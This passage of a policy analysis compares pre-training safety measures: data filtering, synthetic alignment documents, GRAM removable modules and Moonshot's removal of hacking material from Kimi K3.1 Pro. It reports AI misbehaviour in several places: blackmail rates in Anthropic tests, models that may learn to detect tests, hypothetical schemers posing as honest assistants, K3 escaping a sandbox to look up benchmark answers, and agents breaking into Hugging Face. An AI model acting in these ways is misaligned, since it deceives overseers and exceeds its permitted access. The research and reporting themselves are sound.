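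Interventions aimed at behaviour mostly avoid the main objection to a biology filter, the loss of useful science, because adding synthetic documents removes nothing and rewriting is meant to keep the facts. Filtering out text about AI would do more damage than it might seem, because many customers use models to build and study AI systems. A narrow filter for papers on AI control fits Wei's exception for subjects with little dual use, but a blocklist that flags 9% of all documents doesn't. Developers have little reason to use the broad filter, since adding good examples worked better than removing discussion of AI.

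Developers also have a stronger commercial interest in improving a model's behaviour than in removing its knowledge. A company that lets a model run its software wants one that doesn't deceive it or cheat on tests, so developers get some of the benefit if a behavioural measure works.

It is harder to show that an intervention works when it targets behaviour rather than knowledge. A question about a virus has a right answer, and a model that fails to give it across several question formats probably lacks the knowledge. A model's behaviour depends on the situation, the wording and sometimes whether the model detects that it is being tested. OpenAI warns that training on stories about AI safety could make a model better at detecting tests without making it behave better. Such a model would score better but be more dangerous, because its developer would trust it more.

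Test scores can also mislead when a model's training resembles the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in its blackmail test and brought the blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models did.

Post-training rarely restores facts filtered out of the pre-training data unless someone adds them to the post-training data. But it can easily overwrite a behavioural tendency learned earlier, because its purpose is to change how a model behaves. It can also make pre-training interventions on behaviour unnecessary. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios improved behaviour on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up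 under adversarial pressure.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that a model entering post-training might interpret the role of AI assistant as that of an honest helper, or as that of a schemer pretending to be one. Models with either interpretation would give the same answers during training, so training could not correct the wrong one. This is an argument for intervening earlier, since better pre-training data might make the honest interpretation more likely from the start. No experiment has shown this, and it would be very hard to show because the two kinds of model are supposed to look alike on ordinary tests.

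### Would fine-tuning on documents do the same job?

Fine-tuning a finished base model on synthetic documents costs almost nothing in compute. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 200 million tokens of documents:

6 × 100 billion × 200 million = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about $130 at the forum price used earlier. Writing and checking the documents would cost far more, but the developer could try dozens of versions and discard the ones that fail. Adding synthetic text equal to 1% of the tokens throughout the $560 million run would cost about $5.6 million, and the developer would get only one attempt.

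A cheap intervention on behaviour can work well. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI that behaves admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, yet a large, well-built set of documents reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic says the improvement persisted through reinforcement learning, which contrasts with OpenAI's result. The companies used different documents, models and tests, so it isn't clear what explains the contrast. One reason may be that Anthropic's documents explained a specific character and its reasons, while OpenAI's described many unrelated AI systems making a choice.

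An even smaller set of ordinary conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice, did better still. With 3 million tokens of them, Claude Sonnet 4 improved as much on the blackmail test and two similar ones as it did with about 85 million tokens of examples closely resembling the tests. It also did better in a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The misalignment rate was about 1% with the full method, but 19% without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its principles.

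Training on documents and fine-tuning on examples may work best together. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing different written specifications of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them identically. The models ended up with different values depending on which specification their documents discussed. Baines and colleagues likewise found that documents helped most when the later examples were consistent with them.

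Direct comparisons of early and late treatment give conflicting results. Tice and colleagues found that models gave misaligned answers 15.2% of the time after post-training when the documents were added in the last 1% of base-model training, and 13.2% of the time when they were spread throughout, although the late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. In both Korbak's thesis and the work by Maini and colleagues, tagging clearly worked better when it started early. A model may need a great deal of tagged text before it reliably connects the tag with harm, whereas a few hundred million tokens are enough to describe a character.

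OpenAI said it tested the late version because such measures are "easier to derisk than pretraining interventions and therefore more likely to be adopted". A developer with only these studies as evidence would sensibly do the same. To justify changing the whole pre-training run, it would need a study that used the same documents early and late, followed both with the same long reinforcement learning, and found the early version clearly better in agentic work. Tice and colleagues came closest, but their models were too small for agentic tests and did not go through long reinforcement learning.

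## Can removable modules or later training stages lower the cost?

Removable modules could let a developer train one model and offer it both with and without dangerous knowledge. But they complicate the training run, and researchers have tested them only on small models. A simpler option is to train a model on filtered data, then teach the removed subject to a second version for trusted users. Filtering only the data used in later stages of training costs least, but it probably leaves most of the dangerous knowledge in the model.

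### The price of a second model

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities, as Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out. A company may want one version that can discuss advanced virology with a vetted laboratory and another that can't. With filtering alone, it would have to train two models, which Anthropic considers prohibitively expensive for frontier models.

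The number of possible versions doubles with each subject that a user may or may not have access to, so four subjects give 2⁴ = 16 versions. At $560 million a run, training them all from scratch would cost about $9 billion.

### How GRAM works

Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) are meant to provide all 16 versions from one run. Researchers at AE Studio, a software company, developed the method with Anthropic and published it in July 2026. It changes the feed-forward part of each layer of the network, which processes each token separately. Roland and colleagues train the model like this:

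1. They add small groups of extra units to every layer, one group for each dangerous subject. All the groups for one subject make up its module, and the rest of the network is the core.
2. They label the training text as general or as belonging to one of the subjects.
3. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
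4. On general text, the core makes the prediction and learns from it. In a fifth of these batches, a randomly chosen module is switched on and learns too, so that the core works about equally well with or without the modules.
5. After training, the developer deletes the modules that a given group of users shouldn't have.

With four subjects, the output of the feed-forward part is

output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

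where x is the input and each m is 1 if the module is present and 0 if it isn't. The 16 versions are the 16 ways of choosing the four values.

The modules add little computation. In an 800-million-parameter model, each one had about 49 million parameters, so using one added about 6% to the computation for a token. Most training tokens used none, so the modules would have added only 1% or 2% to the computation for the whole run. Roland and colleagues shortened the run slightly to match the compute used to train an ordinary model.

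### Comparison with filtering, unlearning and LoRA

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with separately trained filtered models and with two cheaper methods. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token in unwanted text. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the finished model and trains a small add-on, which it builds by adding the product of two thin matrices to a large one:

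new weights = W + B × A

In the 800-million-parameter model, W had 1,600 × 6,400 numbers, or about 10 million, while B and A together had about 1 million. The team trained a base model on general text only, then trained one add-on per subject on a mix of general text and text about that subject.

Each model was measured by its compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that the ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the two models predict the text equally well, and 0.5 means the ordinary model reached the same loss halfway through its training.

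The first experiment used children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table gives average compute ratios for models of about 26 million parameters.

| Method | General stories | Topic kept | Topic removed | Topic removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
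| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM came very close to filtering in every column. Given a story opening in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring outside his home, the model with the alien module wrote about a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

How cleanly the knowledge separates depends on how often subject text updates the core. When subject text never updated the core, the ratio was 0.69 for a removed topic, but it fell to 0.90 for general stories. When it always did, the ratio rose to 0.97 for general stories and 0.89 for the removed topic, so deleting the module was much less effective.

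The second experiment used more realistic data: 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM and LoRA again performed about as well as filtering on both the subjects they kept and those they removed. General performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. Further training mostly undid MaxEnt's unlearning but restored much less of what the other methods had removed.

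The modules also combined well. With all four present, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone, although no training batch had used all four together. Summing four LoRA add-ons, by contrast, made predictions worse on every kind of text. However, the results cover only six of the 16 possible versions: one with no modules, four with a single module and one with all four.

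### How far the results go

GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering across seven models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Compared with ordinary models of the same size, larger models lost more of their knowledge of the removed subjects and regained less of it in further training. But Roland and colleagues caution that larger models were still better at those subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms.

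The largest model took about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, and the frontier run assumed earlier would take roughly 170,000 times as much. The team trained each of the two largest sizes only once.

The retraining attack was also weak. It used about half a million tokens per subject, while the attack in *Deep Ignorance* used 305 million. Roland and colleagues used the same number of tokens for every model size, so the attack was smaller relative to the training data of larger models, which partly explains why they looked more resistant. They describe the attack as a test against a limited attacker and expect a stronger one to recover some of the knowledge, even from filtered models.

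A more basic problem is that a model can match a filtered one without being ignorant of the removed subjects. In one test at 200 million parameters, the GRAM model with subjects removed had a compute ratio of 0.69 on those subjects, meaning it predicted text about them as well as the ordinary model did about two thirds of the way through training. Much of a technical paper is ordinary English, which a model can learn from other text, and the ordinary model had seen little text on these subjects anyway. The experiments measured only text prediction, so they don't show whether a model without its virology module would fail a virology exam or be less help to someone planning an attack.

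There is good evidence that one modular model can replace several filtered ones at small scale, but much weaker evidence about whether the model would be safe with its modules removed.

### What GRAM adds to a training run

Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It hasn't used GRAM in any production Claude model and says "we're not sure it ever will be". One likely reason, given by Roland and colleagues, is that GRAM would take significant effort to implement and add complexity that frontier developers may prefer to avoid.

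GRAM changes the network and how it learns, and the researchers' scaling experiment shows how this can go wrong. A large training update combines the gradients from many small batches. At the smaller model sizes, all the batches in one GRAM update contained the same kind of text. At 5 billion parameters, the team mixed different kinds in each update, so it needed extra code to keep gradients from one kind of text out of another's module.

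In a separate test at 200 million parameters, this change raised the compute ratio from 0.75 to 1.11 on the subjects the model kept, and from 0.94 to 0.99 on general text. The team had been training more often on the specialised text to make up for the old method's weakness and didn't reduce this when it switched, so the largest model learned its retained subject, virology, better than intended. The fault did no harm in an experiment, but it came from a software detail whose effect grows with the number of batches per update. A frontier developer would want to find such faults before the main run.

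GRAM also needs a label for each subject, although it still works well when some are missing. When the researchers removed half the labels, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 for filtering, which treated unlabelled text as general, and 0.60 for GRAM, which switched on every module for that text. As with selective gradient masking, the relevant module seems to absorb much of the unlabelled material. But the missing labels were random, unlike a real classifier's mistakes. The researchers also had to make the modules much smaller to get good results.

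After release, the developer would have to switch the right modules on for each user while serving many people from the same machines. An error in the access system could give a member of the public the version meant for a virology laboratory. Anyone who stole the model would also get every module, unless the developer stored them separately.

The biggest unknown is whether post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning) would preserve the separation or spread the knowledge back into the core. Roland and colleagues list this among the open questions. If a developer had to post-train each version separately, much of the saving would disappear.

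### Adding the modules after pre-training

A method that does not change the pre-training run would avoid many of these risks. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, moved knowledge into removable parts of already pre-trained models. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts.

They first found the experts that the router chose more often for hazardous text than for general text, and copied eight of them in each layer. They then trained the model so that hazardous text changed only the copies and general text changed only the originals, while the router learned to send each kind of text to the matching experts. Finally, they deleted the copies and used RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remained.

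The table shows the results for Qwen3.5, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters. Guessing would score 25% on either test.

| Version of the model | WMDP-Bio (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 82.4 |
| Copied experts deleted | 62.9 | 78.6 |
| Copied experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 77.2 |
| The same, fine-tuned with the copies put back, then deleted again | 42.8 | 78.7 |
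| The same, fine-tuned without the copies | 63.0 | 79.4 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 81.8 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 82.0 |

Deleting the experts removed only part of the knowledge, and unlearning suppressed most of the rest. Less of the hazardous knowledge returned when the team deleted the copied experts after fine-tuning rather than before (last four rows). A developer using GRAM might therefore do better to keep the modules through post-training and delete them just before release, although nobody has tested this with GRAM.

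The result is less encouraging for open-weight models. Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% score, which depends on putting the copied experts back before fine-tuning, and only the developer can do that. Anyone who downloads the public version has to fine-tune it without them, and in that test the score rose to 63.0%. This happened without an attack, since the team had removed the life-science material from the fine-tuning data. By contrast, in *Deep Ignorance*, training on ordinary text didn't restore the knowledge that filtering had removed.

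The experiment also gives a rare measurement of damage to neighbouring subjects. MMLU fell by 5.2 points. Across the three models the team tested, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for at least 57% of the fall. For Qwen3.5, the average loss in those subjects was therefore at least

5.2 × 0.57 / 0.15 ≈ 20 points

A careful data filter might do less damage. Authorised users would lose much less, because they would get the version with the copied experts.

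### Filter first, then teach a restricted version

O'Brien has proposed a way to serve two groups of users without redesigning the network. The developer trains one base model on filtered data through the end of mid-training, then makes two copies. It post-trains the first copy as usual and offers it to the general public. It trains the second on the text the filter removed, and any other sensitive material it chooses, before post-training that copy too. Only registered users, such as biologists, can use the second copy.

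The extra pre-training would be cheap. If the filter removed 1% of the data, training once on the removed data would cost about 1% of the original run, or $5.6 million. Mixing in an equal amount of general text, to keep the model from losing other skills, would double the cost to about $11 million.

Repeating post-training might cost much more. Reflection AI's reinforcement learning for Beam took about as long as pre-training and used 1.7 times as many processors. A developer that divided its training similarly would spend more on a second round of post-training than it saved by not repeating pre-training. It could instead teach the subject to the finished model, perhaps as a LoRA add-on, but even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so the developer would have to test the restricted version again.

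Experiments by Roland and colleagues support teaching the subject late. Their LoRA models learned each subject only after training on general text, yet performed about as well on it as filtered models that had seen it throughout training. However, the researchers point out that small amounts of specialised text favour LoRA, and that a small add-on may not have the capacity to learn everything in a larger collection.

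O'Brien's approach is less flexible than GRAM because each combination of subjects needs its own copy or add-on, and the add-ons didn't combine well. I doubt this matters much in practice, since most developers would probably need two or three versions rather than 16. A company that trusts a laboratory with virology may be willing to give it access to the other restricted subjects too.

The general version still lacks the removed knowledge. O'Brien guesses that this version would be useful up to about the first year of a PhD, which is enough for most people but not for a researcher who can't or won't register. The developer also still has to change the main training run, so it needs evidence that the filter won't damage the model.

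Still, this looks like the most practical way to keep the protection of filtering while giving some scientists access to the knowledge. Developers already have the methods it needs, and the extra steps come after the most expensive part of pre-training.

### Filtering only the later stages

A developer could also leave pre-training unchanged and filter only the data for mid-training and reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI has tried filtering in mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training used about 2% as many tokens as its pre-training, and at that proportion mid-training would cost about $10 million in the frontier run. If the filter was faulty, the developer could repeat mid-training from the checkpoint saved before it.

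Filtering during mid-training would also largely remove the need to predict a large model's behaviour from small ones. The developer could run mid-training twice from the same frontier checkpoint, once with the filter and once without, and compare the results directly before starting post-training.

The drawback is that the model has already learned from the unfiltered pre-training data. The shares of documents that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier flagged at its 0.5 threshold give an idea of how much. If flagged documents were of average length, then:

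flagged text in pre-training = 0.0094 × 500 billion ≈ 4.7 billion tokens

flagged text in mid-training = 0.0202 × 50 billion ≈ 1.0 billion tokens

Filtering only mid-training would have left more than 80% of the flagged text in the training data. The model would probably answer fewer specialised questions, because mid-training concentrates on science and comes last. But a short period of fine-tuning might restore that knowledge, so filtering only this stage is a poor choice for open-weight models. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* found that starting late can work for measures aimed at behaviour, but omitting a fact from later training data doesn't remove it from a model that has already learned it.

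Mid-training data may matter more than its small size suggests. In *Deep Ignorance*, the two models whose mid-training data was filtered with only the blocklist scored slightly lower on MMLU than the two whose mid-training data also went through the classifier, regardless of the pre-training filter. These are single runs and the differences are small, but they suggest that an imprecise filter in mid-training could noticeably harm general knowledge while removing little dangerous knowledge.

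In reinforcement learning, the material to filter is mostly tasks, such as finding a weakness in a program or correcting a failed laboratory procedure. Leaving out the dangerous tasks could keep a model from getting better at applying what it knows. This may be more useful for limiting hacking skills than biology skills, although practice at ordinary programming would still build many of the skills used in hacking. Repeating reinforcement learning is also expensive when it takes as much computing as Beam's did.

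For a closed model, filtering the later stages could be a reasonable extra precaution, since refusal training and classifiers would still restrict access to the knowledge that remains. *Deep Ignorance* did not test filtering only the mid-training data, but its team released the unfiltered model from before that stage. Training that model on filtered mid-training data would take about 1,400 processor-hours, or roughly $4,300 at $3 an hour, and would show how much knowledge a late filter removes and how quickly an attacker could restore it.

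## Who has adopted these measures, and what moved them?

OpenAI and Moonshot AI are the clearest examples of developers that removed training data to limit a dangerous capability in a model they released. Google and Meta also describe safety filtering, but mostly of abusive, adult or private material. Of these four, only Moonshot has published a test of the same model with and without the removal, and the two scores may differ by only two test questions. Both OpenAI and Moonshot needed few extra resources to make the change. For its open-weight models, OpenAI reused a filter it already had, and Moonshot changed only the later stages of training.

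### OpenAI's filters for weapons knowledge

Developers usually describe their filtering in a system card or model card, a document published with a model that covers its training and safety tests. OpenAI's reported filtering targets have widened. For GPT-4 in 2023, the company reported reducing erotic text in the pre-training data. In the 2024 card for GPT-4o, a closed model, it said it used classifiers to remove data that could contribute to harm, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material.

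In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss. According to the model card, the company reused GPT-4o's CBRN filters on the pre-training data, mainly to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. It later fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying harmful content, so these were also built on filtered pre-training data.

Before releasing the gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the larger of the two, partly to decide whether to release them. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of "High", the level at which OpenAI's policy calls for stronger safeguards. This was a demanding test of the finished model, but it doesn't show what the data filter contributed, because OpenAI published no scores for an unfiltered version,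 which might also have stayed below the threshold. OpenAI also didn't say how much text the filter removed or whether the model lost any legitimate biology knowledge.

Like some developers of open-weight models, OpenAI filtered the training data for GPT-4o, a closed-weight model, to remove dangerous knowledge, even though it had other safeguards for that model.

### Broader filters at Google and Meta

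Google's model card for Gemma 3, an open-weight model from 2025, describes removing child sexual abuse material, some personal information and other sensitive data, and filtering for quality and safety in line with Google's policies. Google tested Gemma 3's knowledge of CBRN weapons and reported that it was low, but didn't attribute this to filtering. For the closed Gemini 2.5, Google lists safety filtering alongside deduplication and quality filtering, but doesn't name any subject it filters for. Google may have filtered weapons material for either model, but these descriptions don't establish that it did.

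Meta at first argued for filtering less. In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, it said it had left toxic text in the pre-training data so that the model would be better at tasks such as detecting hate speech, and so that safety training would need fewer examples. Later research on toxic text, described above, supports that reasoning. For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta removed websites likely to contain unsafe content or a lot of personal data, adult sites, and other sites ranked as harmful under its safety standards. It didn't name any capability it wanted the filtering to remove.

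Some newer developers explicitly leave safety to the later stages of training. Microsoft AI (2026) writes that pre-training and mid-training give its reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, knowledge but don't specify how it should behave. During reinforcement learning, the company teaches the model to follow safety signals. The pre-training clean-up it describes is decontamination, which removes copies of common machine learning test sets so the model can't score well by remembering the answers.

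Beam is a similar case. Reflection AI describes its pre-training data as diverse, curated and high-quality, but bases its main safety claim on refusals. Averaged over several kinds of harm, Beam refuses or steers away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The company also tested the model for risks involving biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control, and commissioned an outside firm to evaluate the model's hacking ability. A developer can use these tests to determine whether a model is too dangerous to release. The refusals offer less protection because Beam's weights are open.

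Anthropic tested filters for CBRN material on smaller models, as described earlier, but hasn't named one among the safeguards for its recent models.

### How Moonshot reduced Kimi's hacking skills

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Before the weights became available, the British and American government testing institutes jointly tested its hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that K3 performed significantly worse than the latest frontier models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the best American models.

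The successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out in late October. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *月之暗面发布K3模型首个重大升级 降低网络攻击能力*. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) describes Moonshot's announcement in detail. The new model uses the same base as K3 and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning.

As this training continued, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws, which it hadn't set out to teach. It traced the improvement to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to some security tasks in reinforcement learning. For the open-weight release, it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

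The company then measured the result on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and Node.js, which runs many web services. For each task, the model receives the program, its source code and a short hint. It gets three attempts to make the program run code an attacker chooses, with the software's usual protections switched on.

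The released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, and a version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that the older K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, solved 85.7%.

News reports differ about which stages of training the removal covered. The Indian Express writes that Moonshot removed cyber-related data from "the training corpus", which could mean all of the training data. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* specifies mid-training and reinforcement learning, as Maier does. The distinction matters because K3's base model still had whatever it had learned about hacking during pre-training when the new training began.

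### Two tasks out of 21

The scores themselves suggest that Moonshot's test was very small. All four are exactly what a test with 21 tasks would produce:

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |

A score given to one decimal place has only about a 2% chance of matching a fraction of 21 by accident, and all four scores match. A test with 42 or 63 tasks would also fit, but only if the number of tasks each model solved happened to be a multiple of two or three, respectively.

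If the test did have 21 tasks, the removal lowered the score by two tasks. Treating the two scores as independent gives

standard error = √(0.905 × 0.095 / 21 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 21) ≈ 10.7 points

95% interval ≈ 9.5 ± 21 points

The true effect could therefore be a large reduction, no reduction or even a slight increase. Comparing the models task by task doesn't help much. If they differed on only two tasks and the removal had no effect, the released model would still do worse on both a quarter of the time. Random variation between training runs adds uncertainty.

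The improvement over K3 is far too large to be chance. Moonshot's extra training raised the number of solved tasks from 7 to 19, and removing the security material lowered it to 17. One would expect such a small drop from a filter applied late to a subject that overlaps heavily with ordinary programming.

The comparison also doesn't show how removing the security material affected the model's coding ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores suggest that the released model is good at coding, but a fair measure of the effect would compare its score with that of the version that kept the security material.

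It is also unclear how quickly someone could restore the lost skill. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3's licence permits users to modify the model. A similar licence for K3.1 Pro would let them train it on their own exploit tasks. The missing skill is probably easy to teach to a model that already solves four fifths of such tasks.

The Indian Express noted that nobody outside the company had verified the results. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 4 November, which would let others test the released model, but no outside test seems to have appeared since. Even with the weights, outsiders couldn't repeat the main comparison unless Moonshot also released the version that kept the security material.

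### A standard that moves with the competition

Moonshot said that it aims "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It considers K3.1 Pro to meet this standard because the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It didn't claim to have made the model safe. Maier reports that the company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that dangerous capabilities should spread gradually.

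By this standard, a small reduction can be enough. On Moonshot's own figures, the version with the security material would have been slightly better at exploits than DeepSeek's model, and the released version is slightly worse. An attacker who can already download DeepSeek's model gains little from Kimi. But each difference is one task out of 21, so the ranking could easily change in a larger test.

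The standard also loosens whenever another company releases a stronger model. If closed models improve quickly, Moonshot can release much more capable hacking tools a few months later and still keep its promise. The comparison with closed models is a weak guide to risk, because Moonshot can't monitor users or block accounts once its weights are public.

### What might have moved Moonshot

Moonshot was under pressure from several sources. Constantin reports that the White House accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and that K3 drew scrutiny in August after escaping a test sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) to look up a benchmark's answers online.

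China proposed export controls about a week before the announcement. The Indian Express describes a draft that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. The draft probably didn't cause the removal unless Moonshot knew about it in advance, because the company must have chosen its training data well before then. But the draft gave Moonshot a good reason to publicise the removal.

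Moonshot may also have had a financial motive. Lianhe Zaobao reports that the company was recently valued at about $50 billion and plans to list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027. A serious attack using its model could hurt that plan, and so could falling behind DeepSeek and Zhipu, the Chinese rivals that K3.1 Pro is meant to keep up with. Removing exploit tasks while keeping coding tasks addresses both concerns, because far more customers choose a model for its coding than for its ability to write exploits.

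None of this proves why Moonshot acted. Its stated reason, that it saw a dangerous skill growing and didn't want to release it in open weights, would be enough on its own to explain the decision.

### What the adopters share

| Model | Weights | Material the developer names | Stage of removal | Effect of removal published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | CBRN, among other harmful content | Pre-training | No |
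| gpt-oss | Open | Harmful content, especially biosecurity | Pre-training | No |
| Gemma 3 | Open | Child abuse material, personal and sensitive data | Pre-training | No |
| Llama 3 | Open | Adult and harmful sites, personal data | Pre-training | No |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | Security text and tasks | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | Yes, for exploits |

Open weights make filtering more likely, for the reasons O'Brien gave, but they don't fully explain who adopts it. OpenAI filtered the training data for GPT-4o, a closed model, while several open-weight developers describe only broad safety filters.

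The small amount of extra work involved may explain more about why the companies adopted these measures. OpenAI could reuse a working filter on gpt-oss, and Moonshot could change the data for stages it was going to run anyway. If the result had been bad, Moonshot could have gone back to K3's base model. Neither company has reported delaying a frontier pre-training run to make a filter work.

Both companies also targeted a specific hazard. A developer that does this can write rules for a classifier, build a test for the capability and check whether filtering lowers the score. "Harmful content" is too vague a target for that. With so few cases, though, any pattern could be a coincidence, and developers may have adopted other filters without announcing them.

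### Why closed developers spend their effort elsewhere

OpenAI has made expensive changes for safety, but its recent ones mainly concern containment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI strengthened the sandboxes, network restrictions and permissions in its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The safeguards it lists include limiting what AI systems can access or affect.

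Containment protects OpenAI from its own models, whatever skill they misuse, and engineers can improve it while a model is in use. A data filter for hacking would have to be in place before training, and it would remove skills the company wants. In the same post, OpenAI says it expects models to soon do most security work, including defending against other models. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, had already reported that the company was strengthening its models for defensive cybersecurity and relying on a "layered safety stack" to reduce the risk. OpenAI therefore has little reason to filter out knowledge of how attacks work.

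Company safety policies also tend to favour late safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members usually start by testing whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold. If it has, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Pre-training has usually finished before those tests, so the developer can add a classifier or restrict access but can't filter the data without restarting pre-training.

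To use a pre-training filter under such a policy, a developer has to predict that the model will cross the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some organisations use risk forecasts to plan their safeguards, because some safeguards take much longer to prepare than others. But a forecast is a weaker reason than a failed safety test to accept a loss of performance. Moonshot didn't need a forecast because it saw the skill appear during post-training, when it could still change the data for the later stages.

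The Frontier Model Forum lists data filtering as a recognised method and recommends combining it with other safeguards. But it doesn't report how many members filter for dangerous capabilities, what they remove or how well the filtering works. The Forum wrote this in June 2025, before most of the experiments described earlier, so some members may have changed their practice since.

### Rules that allow filtering but don't require it

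The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. Its safety and security chapter gives "filtering and cleaning training data" as an example of a suitable safeguard, along with monitoring inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse, and releasing it in stages.

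A developer can therefore satisfy the Code without using data filtering to remove any capability. If classifiers and refusals reduce the risk enough, it can choose them because they cost less. The Code gives developers of open-weight models somewhat more reason to filter. It requires safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, given how the model is released, and refusals in a downloadable model don't withstand fine-tuning for long.

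In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit the Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It describes its existing Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. So far, the laws seem to have led OpenAI to document its approach more than to change its training data.

Under the Code, developers report their safeguards to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. The Office may therefore know about filters that the public doesn't. This protects trade secrets, but it also stops rivals from learning from a filter that worked and researchers from checking a claim that one failed.

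Developers gain little from publishing such results voluntarily, because the results invite criticism if the filter is weak and show customers what the model can't do if it is strong. Moonshot had less to lose than most from its disclosure, because the same figures that showed a reduction also showed that its model was very capable.

### Why filtering didn't spread by itself

Some early supporters expected developers to adopt filtering quickly and voluntarily. They reasoned that a small classifier could easily recognise text about hacking techniques or dangerous pathogens. They also thought that this knowledge was narrow, that most customers didn't need it, and that removing it would barely affect the rest of the model. Professionals who did need it could train specialised models. These supporters expected safety-minded companies to go first, to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits,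 and others to follow once standard tools existed.

They were largely right that running a filter would be cheap and that some companies would act voluntarily. But they underestimated how closely dangerous and useful knowledge are connected, especially in hacking, which was their main example. They proposed removing lists of known flaws, attack techniques and the names of hacking tools. Moonshot removed security text and tasks from two stages of training, but its model still solved 81% of the exploit tasks because general coding skill carried over.

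Supporters also thought it would be some time before models were agentic enough to look up or rediscover the missing knowledge. Frontier models can now do both, so a filter gives less protection than it once would have.

The commercial assumption also failed, because hacking skill turned out to be valuable to AI companies. A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. Specialised models haven't replaced general ones for this work, and OpenAI offers its strongest cyber capabilities to selected users of its main model, so a company that removed those skills would be giving up a product.
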